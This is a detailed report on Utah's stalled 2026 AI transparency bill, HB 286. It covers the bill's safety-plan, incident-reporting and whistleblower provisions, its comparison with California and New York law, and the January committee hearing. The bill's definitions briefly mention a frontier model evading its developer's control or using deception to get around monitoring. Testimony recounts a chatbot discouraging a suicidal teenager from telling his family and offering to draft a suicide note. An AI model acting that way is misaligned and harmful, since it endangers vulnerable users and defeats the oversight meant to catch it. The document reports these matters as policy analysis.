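# How Utah's AI transparency bill, HB 286, stalled in the 2026 legislative session

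## Utah's AI laws, the federal push against state rules, and how a Utah bill moves

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives, sponsored HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, in the Utah Legislature's 2026 session. The bill would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and to report safety incidents to the state. It would also have barred them from punishing employees who raised concerns. On 27 January the committee that heard the bill recommended it by eight votes to none, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). In February the House put the bill on hold without voting on it, and the same month the White House sent Utah legislators a one-sentence memo opposing the bill as "unfixable". The session ended on 6 March, and the last action listed by the legislative tracker BillTrack50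 is that the bill was filed that day with those that had not passed.

HB 286 drew national attention because a Republican White House opposed a Republican legislator's bill in a Republican-run state. President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws two months before the memo. The law firm Mintz, in *White House AI Policy Update*, counted the Utah case among the first in which his administration publicly opposed Republican state legislators after that order.

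### Utah's AI laws before 2026

In 2024 Utah became the first state to enact a law specifically on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, according to the public radio station UPR in *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. The law, SB 149, required companies to disclose when people are interacting with generative AI. It also created a state office for AI and a program in which companies can try out products under an agreement with the state. *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), a separate bill in the Utah Legislature to revise both, gives their official names as the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program. News reports usually call the program the "AI policy lab" or the "sandbox". Participating companies get some protection from liability, and the state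 can study a technology closely before writing rules for it.

In 2025 legislators limited the use of chatbots for mental health treatment, widened the prohibitions on using AI to abuse someone's identity, and set disclosure requirements for businesses, Deseret News (2026) reported. All of these laws cover what a business does with an AI system after it is built. Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, said the merit of Utah's approach was that the state did not tell companies how to develop their models. He also said that AI companies supported the approach.

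Nate Sanders, an executive at SchoolAI, a Utah company that makes chatbots and homework aids for schools, told FOX 13 News that his firm had not felt any overreach from the state (*Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*). But SchoolAI builds classroom products, so its comfort with Utah's rules is weak evidence of how the developers of the largest models would respond to a law written for them.

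Fiefia represents Herriman, a city south-west of Salt Lake City, and worked at Google before he ran for office. In 2025, his first year in the House, he passed an online privacy law, and by 2026 Deseret News was describing him as the legislature's most ardent advocate of holding large technology companies to account. The other key legislator is Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, who had sponsored most of Utah's AI laws.

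### The 2025 moratorium and the Utah letter

The federal effort to stop states from regulating AI began in Congress, where the House passed Trump's budget package, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", in May 2025 with a clause barring such regulation for ten years. Senators replaced the ban with an offer of $500 million in AI infrastructure grants to states that paused enforcement of their AI laws, as Utah's KSL reported in *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*. Supporters of both versions wanted to avoid fifty different sets of rules, which they thought would slow American companies in their competition with China.

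Cox shared the worry about a "hodgepodge" of state laws but wanted to leave room for Utah's own. He said several members of the US House had told his staff they did not know the moratorium was in the package when they voted for it. Some senators also objected on procedural grounds. The package was moving under budget reconciliation, a fast-track process in which the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions unrelated to the budget, and they argued that the moratorium was unrelated.

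Fiefia wrote a letter to Utah's congressional delegation opposing the moratorium. Utah House leaders, including Speaker Mike Schultz, backed the letter, and KSL reported that 62 of the state's 104 legislators supported it. The signers, from both parties, argued that a blanket moratorium would "undermine state sovereignty" and halt work that Utah policymakers were doing with industry. Fiefia also told FOX 13 News that Congress could not act as quickly as a state legislature when a new technology began to hurt people.

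The signers had different objections to the moratorium. Fiefia argued for states' rights in general, telling KSL that states would not hand over control just because the federal government thought it necessary for winning a race. Cullimore's objection was narrower. As he understood it, the moratorium's backers were targeting "foundational regulations", meaning state rules that restrict what kind of technology AI companies may develop. Utah had no such rules, but he objected that the moratorium was drafted broadly enough to cover Utah's laws anyway. If Congress wanted to attach conditions to foundational regulation alone, he said, "I think that'd be appropriate." The letter is therefore good evidence that Utah Republicans would defend their existing laws against the federal government, but much weaker evidence that they would defend a new law directed at AI model developers, which is what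 HB 286 was.

On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the moratorium out of the package.

### The executive order of December 2025

With Congress unwilling to act, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Earlier that year, he had revoked President Biden's AI order in January, released an AI Action Plan in July, and launched the Genesis Mission in November, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025).

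The order's stated policy is to sustain American dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Trump argued that fifty different state regimes make compliance hard, especially for start-ups, that some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce. He wanted Congress to pass a national standard that would preempt, or override, conflicting state laws. Until it did, federal agencies were to use the means they had against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws.

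The first of those means was litigation. Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The task force may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment.

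Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish a review of existing state AI laws, identifying the onerous ones and any that the task force should look at. At a minimum, the review had to cover laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. HB 286 was a disclosure and reporting bill, so it dealt with the same subject as the second category, whether or not a court would have found any of it unconstitutional. The 90 days ran out on 11 March 2026, five days after Utah's session was due to end, so Utah legislators had to decide about the bill before they could know which laws the Commerce Department would object to.

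Section 5 tied federal funding to the list. The federal government pays states to extend high-speed internet through the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) program. Trump told the Commerce Department to make states with listed laws ineligible for the program's "non-deployment" funds, the portion not needed for building networks, as far as federal law allows. Agencies were also to review their discretionary grants and decide whether they could require states not to enact AI laws that conflict with the order's policy or, if states already had such laws, to agree not to enforce them while the grant ran. Because this condition covered enacting new laws, it was relevant to bills as well as existing statutes.

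Two further sections assigned tasks to federal regulators. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

The order's exemption for child safety is in section 8 and limits only a proposal to Congress. In that section, Trump told two of his advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law preempting state AI laws. They were not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure, or on a state government's own purchase and use of AI, and the list was left open for other topics. The sections on the task force, the Commerce review and the funding conditions contain no similar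 limit, so the Attorney General could sue over a state child safety law, and the Commerce Department could list one, without departing from the order's text. The law firm Mintz reads the order in much the same way: it suggests that some child safety laws may escape preemption, but it does not exempt every state AI law with a child safety rationale.

Utah's existing AI laws seemed safe. In January 2026, state Senate leaders told Deseret News that the White House had "backed away" from litigation over Utah's approach. This assurance came only from the Utah side and concerned laws already enacted.

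### How a bill moves through the Utah House

The *Utah Constitution* limits the annual general session to 45 calendar days, not counting federal holidays. The 2026 session ran from 20 January to 6 March. Republicans held majorities of 61 to 14 in the House and 23 to 6 in the Senate, according to Ballotpedia's *2026 Utah legislative session*. A bill needs 38 votes to pass the House, so Republicans could pass or block any bill there without Democratic votes.

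Every bill gets three readings by title in each chamber. After the first reading, a House bill goes to the House Rules Committee, whose members the speaker appoints. Under the Utah Legislature's *House Rules Committee* provisions, that committee can hold the bill or recommend sending it to a standing committee, which specializes in a subject. The Legislature's *Rules Governing the Rules Committee and the Standing Committees* divides a standing committee's hearing into four phases: the sponsor presents the bill, members ask clarifying questions, the public comments, and the committee acts. With a few exceptions, the House cannot pass a bill without a standing committee's favorable recommendation.

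The committee may also replace the bill with a substitute. The legislature's joint rules, in *Bills and Resolutions*, define a substitute as a new bill on the same subject that replaces the old one's title and body. It becomes the bill once the House adopts the committee's report. HB 286 went through this step and reached the floor as its first substitute.

The bill then goes on the third reading calendar, the list of bills awaiting debate and a final vote. Members take bills in calendar order unless 38 of them decide otherwise, according to the Utah Legislature's *House Floor Procedures*. The sponsor opens and closes the debate, and members may offer amendments or another substitute. If the bill passes, it goes to the Senate, which must also pass it.

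At any point in the debate, a member may move to "circle" the bill, which holds it in place on the calendar. The motion needs only a majority of the members present, and while it is pending, they may debate the motion but not the bill. If the motion passes, amendments that the House has already adopted survive and pending ones lapse. Only the bill's chief House sponsor can then move to uncircle it, and this motion also needs a majority. The sponsor can make it on any day that the House is taking up House bills, but has little reason to try without the votes.

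Members often circle a bill for a harmless reason, such as an amendment that is not ready. Circling also lets them stop a bill without going on record. The presiding officer must take an electronic or roll call vote on final passage, and the names go into the House journal. But a motion to circle can pass by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted unless at least five members ask for a count.

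A circled bill can run out of time. Except for appropriations bills, the House may not consider its own members' bills after day 42 unless 50 members vote to suspend the rule. The Utah Legislature's *House Schedule* (2026) lists day 42 as Tuesday 3 March. The House can also send bills from the third reading calendar back to the Rules Committee, which recommends the ones that should return and in what order. Legislators call this "sifting", and it lets the committee keep a bill in committee by not recommending it. Any representative may move to return a bill to the calendar. The motion needs a majority of the members present, or two-thirds in the last three days of the session.

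A failed bill formally ends when its enacting clause, the opening words "Be it enacted by the Legislature of the state of Utah", is struck. Members can vote to strike the clause at any time in the session, which kills the bill permanently, although a representative may introduce an identical one under a new number. Far more often, the clause is struck without a vote, because the Utah Legislature's joint rules automatically remove it from every bill that has not passed by the final adjournment. A note in a bill's official history that its enacting clause was struck on the last day therefore does not mean that legislators voted the bill down.

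## What HB 286 would have required

In the first substitute of HB 286, published as the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), one part set out what AI developers had to publish and report, and the other protected their employees from retaliation. It would have taken effect on 6 May 2026. The largest developers would have had to write, publish and follow their own safety plans, but the bill set no standard for how safe a model had to be and gave the state no power to approve or block a release.

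### Which developers and which risks the bill covered

A developer's duties depended on its revenue and how much computing power it had used. A "frontier model" was a general-purpose AI model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. That count included fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer could cross the threshold by continuing to train a smaller model. Anyone who had trained such a model, or had begun to, was a "frontier developer". The bill exempted universities doing purely academic research. A frontier developer was "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties applied only to large frontier developers.

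The bill defined a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of shares did not count. The harm also had to come about in one of these ways:

- the model helps someone to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
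- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excluded information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model had not materially contributed to that harm.

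HB 286 defined a "child safety risk" as a material and foreseeable risk that a chatbot would treat even one minor in a way that, if a person did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress. The rule would have applied to "covered chatbots", which minors were likely to use and which had at least a million monthly active users. Because a chatbot has no legal state of mind, developers would have had to consider whether a person who wrote the same messages would legally have acted intentionally or recklessly. The bill did not define severe emotional distress, so developers would also have had to decide which upsetting conversations qualified.

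HB 286 would have required a large frontier developer to plan for the risks to children from any covered chatbot it operated, even one that ran on a smaller, cheaper model instead of a frontier model. The developer would not have had to do this for chatbots that other companies built on its models. A company that ran a popular companion app but had not trained a frontier model would have had no duties under the bill.

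### The two plans and the duty to follow them

HB 286 would have required every large frontier developer to publish a public safety plan on its website. The plan would have had to describe in detail how the developer decided whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it did to reduce that risk, and how it considered the results before releasing the model. It would also have had to explain how the developer responded to incidents, used national and international standards, and protected unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). A large frontier developer that operated a covered chatbot would also have needed a similar plan for child protection.

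The bill required both plans to explain how the developer used third parties to assess risks, but it set no minimum for outside testing. Fiefia told the committee that he had already dropped a mandatory third-party audit and the creation of safety protocol standards, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*.

The duty to comply would have given the plans legal force. If a developer promised that outside experts would test every new model and then skipped the test, it would have violated the bill even if the model harmed nobody. A developer could have reduced its risk of a violation by promising little, and the main pressure to promise more would have come from people who compared its plan with others. A developer could also have weakened its plan later, provided that it published the new version and a justification within 30 days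 of any material change.

Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, or putting one into a covered chatbot, a large frontier developer would have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. It would also have had to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved and what else it had done to carry out its plan.

Developers could have redacted these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They would have had to describe what kind of information they had removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allowed, and keep the full text for five years.

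The bill would have regulated some of what developers did before releasing a model, through disclosure and their own commitments. The public safety plan would also have had to cover risks from models that a developer used only internally, including the risk that such a model would get around human oversight. Fiefia told the committee that the bill "doesn't touch development", which was true in the sense that developers would not have needed permission to train a model or had to change how they trained one.

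### Reports to the state

A large frontier developer had 15 days from discovering a safety incident to report it to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Safety incidents included "child safety incidents", in which a covered chatbot actually behaved toward a minor in the way described above. They also included "critical safety incidents":

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification, theft or accidental release;
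- harm on the catastrophic scale;
- loss of control of a frontier model that injured or killed someone, or that materially increased catastrophic risk;
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer would have had 24 hours to tell a law enforcement or public safety agency about a critical safety incident that posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. That deadline would not have applied to child safety incidents, so a developer that learned its chatbot was encouraging a teenager to attempt suicide would have had 15 days to report it, unless the case also qualified as a critical safety incident.

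At least every three months, large frontier developers would also have had to send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They could have asked the office to approve a different schedule. The office could have shared these summaries and the incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. It could have withheld them from the public if the conditions in Utah's records law were met. From November 2027, it would have sent a legislative committee a yearly report with anonymized totals and suggested changes to the law.

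If the federal government set reporting requirements that were substantially equivalent or stricter, the bill would have allowed, but not required, the office to create an alternative way for developers to comply. The provision covered only reporting, so developers would still have had to publish their plans.

### Whistleblowers

The whistleblower rules would have protected employees of every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A developer could not have fired, threatened or otherwise penalized an employee for giving the office information about a violation of the bill's first part or about a specific and substantial threat to public safety or to a minor. The employee would have had to reasonably believe the information and report it in writing. The office would have had to keep the employee's identity secret, except in criminal proceedings. Developers also could not have used contracts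 to stop employees from reporting.

Large frontier developers would also have had to set up an anonymous internal reporting process. They would have had to give an employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and brief their officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any whom the employee had accused.

HB 286 would have let employees sue over retaliation. An employee would have had to show that the protected report more likely than not caused the retaliation. An employee who won could have received reinstatement, double back pay, actual damages and legal costs. The bill would not have protected employees who knowingly or recklessly gave false information. An employer could have recovered its legal fees from such an employee, or from one whose lawsuit had no reasonable basis.

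### Penalties, the first substitute and the cost

A large frontier developer that violated the publication, honesty or reporting rules would have faced a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general could have sued for the penalty, on behalf of the office. These penalties would not have applied to retaliation, which the bill left to lawsuits by employees.

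The first substitute made few changes to the Utah Legislature's original *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), dated 19 January. It named Senator Michael McKell as the Senate sponsor, corrected two cross-references and added an enforcement account, but left every threshold, duty, deadline and penalty the same. The account would have received the penalties and settlements that the attorney general won, along with any money the legislature added. The attorney general could have used it for investigations, legal costs, expert advisers and equipment, but only after the legislature had appropriated the money.

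The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) estimated that enforcement and reporting would cost the Department of Commerce $54,800 in the first year and $208,000 a year after that. It rated the likely increase in regulatory burden as "medium". The maximum penalty for a first violation would have equaled nearly five years of the ongoing cost. But under the substitute, penalties would have paid for the attorney general's work, and the Commerce Department would still have needed its own funding. The fiscal note treats penalties as ordinary General Fund revenue, which matches the original bill better than the substitute.

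### How the rules would have applied to three invented developers

A hypothetical company, Alder, has trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, less than half the threshold. It has $2 billion in revenue and a chatbot with 5 million monthly users, many of them teenagers. HB 286 would not have required anything of Alder, not even a child protection plan, because Alder is not a frontier developer. If Alder spent another 7 × 10^25 operations on further training of the same model, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and Alder would become a large frontier developer.

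Suppose a company called Brook has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but has only $80 million in revenue and no affiliates. Under HB 286, it would have been a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have had to produce plans, summaries or incident reports. If Brook falsely announced that it had tested its model for help with biological weapons and found no danger, it would have broken the bill's rule against materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic or child safety risks, which applied to every frontier developer. The rule exempted reasonable statements made in good faith, but this one would not have qualified. Still, HB 286 would have given the state no way to punish Brook, because its civil penalties covered only large frontier developers. An employee who reported the false claim to the office would have had protection from retaliation, and the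 state could still have used any other law that applied.

Cairn, a hypothetical developer, has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, has $3 billion in revenue and runs a chatbot with 40 million monthly users. On 1 June it discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of its newest model. On 10 July it discovers that its chatbot urged a 15-year-old to hurt himself, and that he did. Cairn's reports are due by 16 June and 25 July, and it sends neither. If a court counted each missing report as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 million for the first and $3 million for the second, a total of $4 million, or a little over 0.1 percent of Cairn's revenue. Cairn could owe more if it had also broken its own published plans for responding to incidents. The bill did not specify whether a report that stayed overdue for months would count as one violation or several.

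### California's and New York's laws

Fiefia's bill closely followed California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025. Much of its wording is identical to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The gap in the Brook example also exists in California's law. SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies only to large frontier developers.

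Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, after negotiating an amendment with lawmakers. They introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. At the time of Utah's committee hearing in January, she had signed only the original version, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). That version was much stricter than HB 286 on catastrophic risk, because it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

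The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* dropped that ban. It also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a date also given in the official code (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

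| | HB 286 | California SB 53 | New York, signed December 2025 | New York, amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test, besides 10^26 operations | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue | $100 million spent on computing | $500 million revenue |
| Child protection plan | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
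| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours |
| Report on stolen weights if nobody is hurt | Yes | No | Only with evidence of increased risk of critical harm | No |
| Regular reports on internal use | Every three months | Every three months | No | Every three months |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees of frontier developers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | None | None |
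| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

HB 286 was less strict than California's SB 53 in several ways. SB 53 requires every frontier developer, including small ones, to report critical safety incidents and publish basic information about each new model. It also requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year. Its whistleblower rules cover fewer employees than HB 286 would have, but they make cases easier to win. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to the punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

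New York's amended law imposes costs and paperwork that Utah's bill did not. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new state office, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's expenses. The office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law. John Bailey compared the three states' laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and considered mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

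### TechNet's claim that the bill went further

TechNet, a network of technology executives, opposed HB 286 at the January hearing. Andrew Wood, its executive director for Colorado and the central United States, called the bill an "overly prescriptive and untested approach" that went well beyond what California and New York had adopted. He argued that the bill added requirements and accelerated timelines, Utah News Dispatch reported.

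Wood was mostly wrong about timelines. HB 286 gave developers 15 days to report incidents, the same as California and five times the 72 hours allowed under either version of New York's law. New York's deadline was public at the time, since the New York State Senate's announcement of the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, contrasted it with California's. Wood had a small point about publication, because HB 286 required risk summaries before a model's release, while California and the amended New York law also accept them at release.

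"Overly prescriptive" is also hard to defend when HB 286 is compared with other states' laws. Like California's law, the bill would have let developers choose their own safety measures and then required them to follow those measures. The New York act, which Hochul had signed in December but which had not yet taken effect, required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place and prohibited some releases outright. Its maximum penalties were ten times as high as those in HB 286.

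Wood was right that the bill added requirements. Neither SB 53 nor either version of the RAISE Act requires a child protection plan, summaries of child safety assessments or reports of harm to individual children. Fiefia agreed that the child protection plan was the more restrictive part of his bill and that other states did not require one.

HB 286 also made smaller additions on catastrophic risk. California counts only "expert-level" help with weapons, while HB 286 counted any assistance that contributed materially to a catastrophe. It also banned misleading omissions, whereas California bans only misleading statements. The most significant addition was a wider definition of a critical safety incident. In the example above, HB 286 would have required Cairn to report the theft of its weights even though nobody was hurt, which neither California's law nor New York's amended law requires.

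Supporters of HB 286 tended not to mention that its reporting deadlines would have applied to more kinds of incident than SB 53's. Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter article defending the bill against the White House's AI adviser, correctly noted that the deadlines themselves were the same and fairly identified child safety as the main addition, but it left out the wider range of incidents.

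Wood also objected that the bill "improperly conflates" child safety with technical rules for frontier models, and that this made several provisions unworkable. The bill gave each subject its own plan, definition of risk and summary, so a developer could have handled them separately. But combining them caused a different problem, as the Alder example shows. HB 286 used the computing power behind a model to decide which companies needed a child protection plan, although computing power is a poor predictor of whether a chatbot will harm a child. As a result, the bill's most distinctive requirement would have missed popular chatbots from companies that had never trained a frontier model.

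## January to 5 February 2026: the committee vote and the halt on the House floor

Fiefia released HB 286 on 19 January, the day before the session opened. The bill moved quickly at first. It had its first reading on 20 January, received its fiscal note on 23 January and went to the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee on 26 January, according to the Utah Legislature's log of actions. The committee heard it the next day.

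Fiefia was also preparing a second AI bill, based on recommendations from the state's AI policy lab. It would have let the Utah Department of Commerce restrict chatbots that showed young users explicit content or encouraged self-harm. He told Deseret News that both bills came "from the same place": AI was already shaping children's lives and the rules had not caught up. Cullimore had warned that HB 286 could conflict with the December executive order. Fiefia answered that he shared the goal of American leadership in AI and wanted to work with the administration "and not fight it".

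### The January poll

The press release announcing the bill, which Utah Policy published as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, claimed the support of "a staggering 90% of Utah voters". The figure came from a January survey by Public Opinion Strategies that two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, had paid for. Secure AI Project promotes laws to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, and Encode AI had campaigned against the federal moratorium on state AI laws. Both groups praised HB 286 in the press release.

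Of the voters surveyed, 90 percent wanted to require AI developers to adopt protocols for handling "critical risks" and keeping children safe, and 76 percent strongly supported this. Deseret News, which obtained the poll, reported that more than 90 percent backed every component of the bill. It also reported that 78 percent wanted legislators to prioritize AI safety bills, 71 percent worried that Utah would regulate AI too little, and 61 percent opposed Trump's order against state AI laws.

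The poll is good evidence that the bill's aims were popular and that legislators risked little with voters by supporting it. It is weaker evidence of support for HB 286 itself. As the press release described it, the question included two benefits and no drawbacks, and few people object to protecting children. Voters could also have agreed without realizing that companies would write their own protocols.

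The Institute for Family Studies' *Utah Poll* (2026), which neither group paid for, produced lower numbers on a different question. It covered more than 500 Utah voters, as part of a national survey of 6,200 in December 2025, before HB 286 was public. Sixty-three percent of Utah's Republican voters and 68 percent of its Democratic voters supported states' right to regulate AI. Most Utah voters also favored fining AI companies for four of the five kinds of harm in the survey, especially catastrophes and harm to children. The institute is not neutral, because it published these results to argue against the White House memo. But its figures on state regulation are close to the 61 percent in the first poll who opposed Trump's order. Together they suggest that around six in ten Utah voters would have sided with the state in a dispute with Washington, a majority but far short of 90 percent.

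In March the Sutherland Institute (2026), a conservative think tank in Utah, published a poll it had run with Y2 Analytics. Voters again broadly supported AI regulation, but they held parents, technology companies and schools more responsible than the government for children's safety. Either side could have used that result, because HB 286 left the choice of safety measures to companies, while its opponents wanted to rely on informed users instead of a new law.

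### Fiefia's case to the committee

The committee heard HB 286 on 27 January, in a meeting that ran from 2:19 to 3:30 p.m. and covered two other bills. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list three presenters for HB 286: Fiefia, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Scott Wisor, the policy director of Secure AI Project. Secure AI Project was one of the groups that had paid for the poll.

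Fiefia began by telling the committee about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. *Bill seeks greater accountability from large AI companies on child safety* (Ginos, 2026) has the fullest account of Fiefia's remarks, although it gives Adam the wrong surname. Fiefia said Adam first used the chatbot for homework and later confided in it about depression and thoughts of self-harm. The chatbot discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt, and offered to draft a suicide note. Fiefia blamed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for rushing out that version of the model to keep up with a competitor, which he called "a business decision that put speed and market pressure ahead of safety".

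HB 286 could have prevented a death like Adam's only if a company's own plan contained adequate safeguards and the threat of penalties made the company follow them. The bill would not have stopped a company from releasing a model early, and it did not prescribe how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager.

Fiefia also stressed that the bill contained "no content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms." When members asked whether it went too far, he replied that he had already dropped outside audits and protocol standards from it, Utah News Dispatch reported. He argued that AI companies had already committed to improving their safety protocols and that the state was now asking them to post those protocols publicly.

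Gordon-Levitt was in Utah for the Sundance Film Festival, he explained in *Protecting Kids from Amoral AI* on the website of his company, HitRecord. National groups that had worked with Fiefia on the bill put the two men in touch, according to Deseret News (2026). Gordon-Levitt told the committee that he had three young children and was "worried for them", TheWrap reported in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Travels to Utah to Support State’s AI Transparency Bill*. While writing a film about AI, he had talked to people inside the largest AI companies and concluded that making money was the industry's only guiding principle.

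He also told the committee that there were "virtually no laws governing" AI. That was an exaggeration, since Utah had passed several AI laws since 2024 and California had enacted SB 53 four months earlier. His complaint about federal inaction was more accurate, because Congress had passed no safety law for frontier models. During the visit he met Cullimore, McKell (the bill's Senate sponsor) and Attorney General Derek Brown, whose office would have enforced the bill.

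### The witnesses and the objections

Ten members of the public spoke after the presentation. Seven supported the bill, two opposed it, and the minutes record one resident, Seth Stewart, as speaking "to the bill" without taking a side. Six of the seven supporters came from organizations, most of them concerned with children and technology:

- Corinne Johnson, founder and president of Utah Parents United
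- Elizabeth Jenkins, an adviser to the Child First Policy Center
- Allie Terry, co-founder of G-Rated School
- Sarah Sanchez, owner of Tame Your Tech
- Kathleen Barlow, founder of Smartphone Free Childhood US
- Melissa McKay, president of the Digital Childhood Institute

The seventh, Connor Sykes, spoke as a resident. Some parents compared AI with social media, which they linked to anxiety and depression in children. The child protection plan had thus brought the bill local supporters whom its rules on stolen model weights and biological weapons would probably not have attracted. No AI developer testified under its own name.

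May Kennedy, chief of staff at the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, spoke against the bill. Her colleague Kevin Frazier had criticized both of Fiefia's AI bills in Deseret News the week before. He argued that AI companies already improve their products quickly in response to the market, and that the bills blamed AI for much deeper mental health problems among young Americans. He wanted the state to help residents make informed decisions instead of regulating based on "speculative fears" and "a handful of unrepresentative users".

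Frazier and Fiefia disagreed about how competition affects safety. Fiefia thought it had made safety an afterthought, and his main example was the Raine case. Frazier doubted that rare cases justified new rules. HB 286 would have produced some of the evidence needed to settle their disagreement by requiring developers to report serious harm to individual children and the state to publish yearly totals. Even someone who shares Frazier's doubts therefore has a reason to favor the bill, provided that the reporting burden is modest.

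Frazier also raised the First Amendment, arguing that the bills could control what information people get from AI. This objection fits Fiefia's chatbot bill better than HB 286, which did not regulate what a chatbot could tell adults or children. A developer could instead have argued that HB 286 violated its free speech rights by forcing it to publish statements about its own products. Trump had raised that kind of problem with disclosure laws in his December order.

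The last witness, Andrew Wood of TechNet, objected to combining child safety and frontier model rules. He predicted that the resulting uncertainty would discourage companies from developing and deploying AI in Utah. The bill's thresholds weaken his point about development, since a Utah start-up that had not trained a frontier model would have had no duties. A large developer could conceivably have withheld a chatbot from Utah to avoid the child safety rules, but it would still have faced most of the bill's other requirements in California.

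Fiefia told Deseret News that his bill was drawing national attention because, while other states had considered AI transparency bills, Utah's was the first to include child safety. He described the duty to the committee as simple: "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe". This explained why he wanted child safety in the bill, but it did not answer Wood's complaint that the combined rules would be hard to apply. Dropping the audits had not won TechNet's support, although Fiefia had told Deseret News that he was working with "all of tech and AI companies" on a consensus.

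### The committee vote

The committee voted 8–0 to replace the original HB 286 with the first substitute, then 8–0 to recommend the substitute to the House. Representative Doug Owens, a Democrat, made both motions. Representatives Colin Jack and Verona Mauga attended the start of the meeting but missed both votes. Jack returned in time to vote on the next bill, and Mauga was absent for all the remaining votes, so their absence is not evidence of their views on HB 286.

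Fiefia sat on the committee and voted for his own bill, so seven other members supported it. Their votes show that the bill had some support in both parties and that TechNet's testimony had not persuaded any of them to vote against it. But they are a poor guide to how the full House would have voted, because the committee also approved the other two bills it considered that afternoon with no votes against, and members who recommend a bill in committee can still oppose it on the floor.

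### The floor session of 5 February

On 28 January the House received the committee's report, and the first substitute became the working version of the bill. The bill was on the third reading calendar by the next day, and the House reached it on Thursday 5 February.

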